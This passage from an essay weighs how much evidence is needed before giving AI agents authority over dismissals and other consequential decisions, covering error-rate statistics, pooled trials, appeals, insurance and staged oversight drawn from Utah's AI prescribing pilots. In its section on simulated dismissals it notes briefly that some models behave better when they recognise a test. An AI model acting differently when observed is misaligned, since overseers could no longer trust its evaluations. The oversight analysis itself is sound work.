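| 1% | 299 | 15 days | 299 years |

The first row is the standard for the returnable stock order in the earlier example. The second is roughly the standard for the dismissal, and the third is the standard for the dismissal when the agent could ask a reviewer instead of acting alone.

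These are best cases because they assume the agent makes no errors. With one error, it needs about 470 cases to show an error rate below 1%. Even a good agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a mistake. Money decisions are also not fully independent, so the real times will be longer, but even ten times longer is only five months.

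The best argument for starting with money is that the owner sees results within weeks, has agreed to the risk, can cap the loss and can usually see the mistakes. A month of ordering stock may also expose a weakness that would matter in managing staff, such as forgetting what happened last week, before anyone loses a job because of it.

But the 3/*n* rule applies only to the kind of decision the agent has been making. Three hundred good candle orders put no upper limit on its rate of wrongful dismissals, and another 3,000 wouldn't change that.

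Minor decisions about staff would be a better intermediate stage. A shop that dismisses one person a year might also handle 50 leave requests and issue a dozen warnings, and an employer can withdraw a mistaken warning far more easily than a dismissal. Unlike ordering stock, these decisions also involve hearing excuses and treating people alike. Even so, at a dozen warnings a year, the shop would take 25 years to issue 300.

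A "clean" case is also harder to recognise when it concerns a person. The owner will find the unsold candles, but a wrongly dismissed worker may leave without challenging the decision. If only half of all mistakes are discovered, 300 cases with no known mistake show only that the error rate is below 2%, instead of 1%. If one in ten is discovered, the limit is 10%, which is higher than the rate allowed in the dismissal example.

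### Pooling cases and simulating them

One shop can't supply enough dismissals to establish a record for an agent, but a company that sells the same agent to thousands of shops could. If each shop dismisses one worker a year, 300 shops would produce 300 cases in a year. But the agent's model may be replaced before the year is over. Luna appears to have run on three models in eight months, and a new model needs a new record. If each model lasts four months, the seller would need 900 shops to collect 300 cases in that time.

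Cases from the same employer also resemble one another, because the agent reads the same handbook and the same manager writes its instructions. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases from each employer and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. For example, if *ρ* is 0.1, 300 cases from ten employers, 30 from each, count as only about 300/3.9, or 77, independent cases. A record with no errors then shows an error rate below about 4%. A seller should therefore collect a few cases from many employers instead of many from its biggest customers.

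Employers must not choose which cases to submit for review, since they would leave out the embarrassing ones. Utah has outside auditors and academic health organisations review decision logs with the patients' identities removed, and something similar could work for personnel files. In a shop with five employees, though, a detail such as being late 17 times would still identify the worker after the name is removed.

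Simulated dismissals are quick, harm nobody and can expose unequal treatment. They are much worse at showing that an agent is safe, because whoever wrote the files decided which facts would matter, and because some models behave better when they recognise a test. An employer could reasonably use them to decide whether an agent may enter stage 1.

Stage 1 then supplies real cases. The agent gives sealed advice on every disciplinary case at hundreds of employers, while managers decide as they normally would. An independent panel later judges the cases where the agent and the manager disagreed, along with a sample of those where they agreed. The experiment leaves no worker worse off. This is probably the only practical way to collect hundreds of real dismissal cases before an agent influences any of them, but it requires cooperation between employers that have little reason to volunteer.

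### Making mistakes easier to correct

Because proving that an agent is reliable takes so long, an employer might do better to reduce the damage from a mistake. In the earlier dismissal example, a wrongful dismissal lost 15,000 and a justified one gained 1,500, so the agent had to be right 91% of the time.

Suppose that a dismissal takes effect two weeks after the agent decides, and that the worker stays at work meanwhile and can appeal to a person. The wait lowers the gain from a justified dismissal to 1,300, but a mistake that the appeal catches costs 500 instead of 15,000. If appeals catch half of the mistakes, the average loss from a mistake is 7,750, the threshold falls to 7,750/9,050, or 0.86, and the number of clean cases needed to show that the agent passes falls from 32 to 20. If appeals catch nine in ten, the average loss is 1,950, the threshold is 0.60, and six clean cases are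 enough. These figures leave out the cost of hearing appeals that fail.

A good appeal can therefore do more than many years of extra evidence about the agent, but only if it comes before the dismissal takes effect and people use it. Most people whom Michigan's computer wrongly accused of fraud never won an appeal, because few people appealed. An employer could fix that by holding a hearing unless the worker declines one. If the person running the hearing must also confirm the dismissal for it to take effect, the agent is back at stage 2, which may be as far as its authority over dismissals should go.

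Written reasons help the appeal work, and producing them takes an agent almost no effort. They should include the records behind the decision, because an agent can write a persuasive explanation based on an incorrect attendance log. At Andon Market, a worker who saw the 17 late arrivals listed in writing could have replied by citing Luna's message about not worrying too much.

Some accused workers can't stay at work during the wait, and suspending them on full pay then protects both sides. Two weeks of full-time pay at $20 an hour is $1,600, which is expensive for a small shop, so owners will want to keep paid suspension for serious accusations.

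Employer liability, insurance and compensation funds pay for mistakes afterwards. They mostly move a worker's loss to somebody else, but that can make employers choose their agents more carefully. Suppose employers had to pay into a fund that gives each wrongly dismissed worker 14,000. If an agent is wrong in 5% of dismissals, employers would have to pay in 700 per dismissal on average. If it is wrong in 10%, they would have to pay in 1,400, which is almost the whole gain from a justified dismissal, and most employers would no longer want that agent.

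A fund still pays if the shop has closed, and so does insurance. An insurer that covers thousands of shops would also hold the pooled record that no single shop has, and could charge more for agents that attract more claims. But an insurer learns of mistakes only through claims, so an agent that mainly wrongs people who never complain would look cheap to insure. Utah requires companies in its prescribing pilots to carry insurance that explicitly covers errors by the AI, or to insure themselves, before they enrol a patient. A licensed physician's name also goes on every prescription. Employers could similarly name a manager on every dismissal letter, although this helps only if that manager can reverse the decision.

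The same approach suits benefits well. If an office keeps paying until a person has heard the claimant's appeal, a mistaken decision to stop the benefit does little harm, and the office risks only some overpayments. For homes, the approach works best before the landlord files in court. A fund could advance the disputed rent to the landlord for a month while somebody compares the ledger with the bank statement. The landlord would lose nothing by waiting, and a tenant who had paid would not get a court record.

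### Pressure to move up

Critics of staged schemes expect agents to be given more authority whether or not the evidence supports it. Reviewing fewer of an agent's decisions saves money, which gives organizations a reason to move it to the next stage. If a review costs 300, a chain that dismisses 1,000 people a year spends 300,000 on reviewing every case and 30,000 on reviewing a tenth of them. A manager who proposes the change can point to a saving of 270,000, while the people it might harm don't yet know that it could affect them.

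Sampling also works badly at low volume. A firm that dismisses 30 people a year and checks one case in ten will read three files a year. If its agent got worse and started making mistakes in 5% of cases, the firm would take nearly seven years on average to read a file with a mistake in it. By then it would have wrongly dismissed about ten people. A monthly 10% sample makes sense for acne cream if thousands of people use it, but hardly any employer dismisses enough people for stage 4 to be safe.

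Utah's experience supports both sides on drift. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because a physician was still approving every renewal, and it reassured the board that the system could not start new prescriptions (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). Within six months, the state had authorised Nolla's system to start them.

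*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) had warned that letting AI renew prescriptions could look like a modest step and that similar pilots would follow. Utah went further before it had solid evidence that the first pilot helped anyone. About three months into that pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

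Yet Doctronic's own system had not gained more authority. Fortune (2026) reported in January that it needed no doctor, but in April it was still in its first phase, and the later change to 250 prescriptions per drug group made it harder to reach the next one. Nolla's permission to issue new prescriptions also covers only low-risk acne treatments. Each pilot seems to have kept to its written conditions, while the programme as a whole expanded. An employer should expect the same and set a limit on the whole programme, for instance by stating that no stage includes dismissing people on sick leave.

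Employers can make it harder for an agent's authority to drift by setting the conditions for each stage before the agent starts, having somebody outside the business approve each move, and letting the authority expire unless that person renews it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy adds a rule that a company that misses a benchmark can't advance, rather than simply getting more time to reach it. If the model changes, the agent should go back at least one stage.

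Delaying an agent's authority can also harm people. Suppose managers are right in 85% of dismissals and the agent would be right in 95%. Over 300 cases in stage 1, managers would wrongly dismiss 45 people and the agent would have wrongly dismissed 15, so 30 more people would lose their jobs because of the test. But nobody knows the agent's accuracy before the test. If it were only 75%, letting the agent decide immediately would wrongly dismiss 30 more people than leaving the decisions to managers. An employer who thought the two accuracy rates equally likely would save no jobs on average by skipping the test, and wouldn't learn whether managers or the agent should decide later cases.

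That calculation changes if earlier tests have shown that the agent is much more likely to be the good one than the bad one. At odds of nine to one, skipping stage 1 would save an average of 24 people from wrongful dismissal over those 300 cases. An employer confident of those odds could move early to stage 2, where the agent's advice can prevent some of the managers' mistakes and a person still hears the worker before any dismissal.
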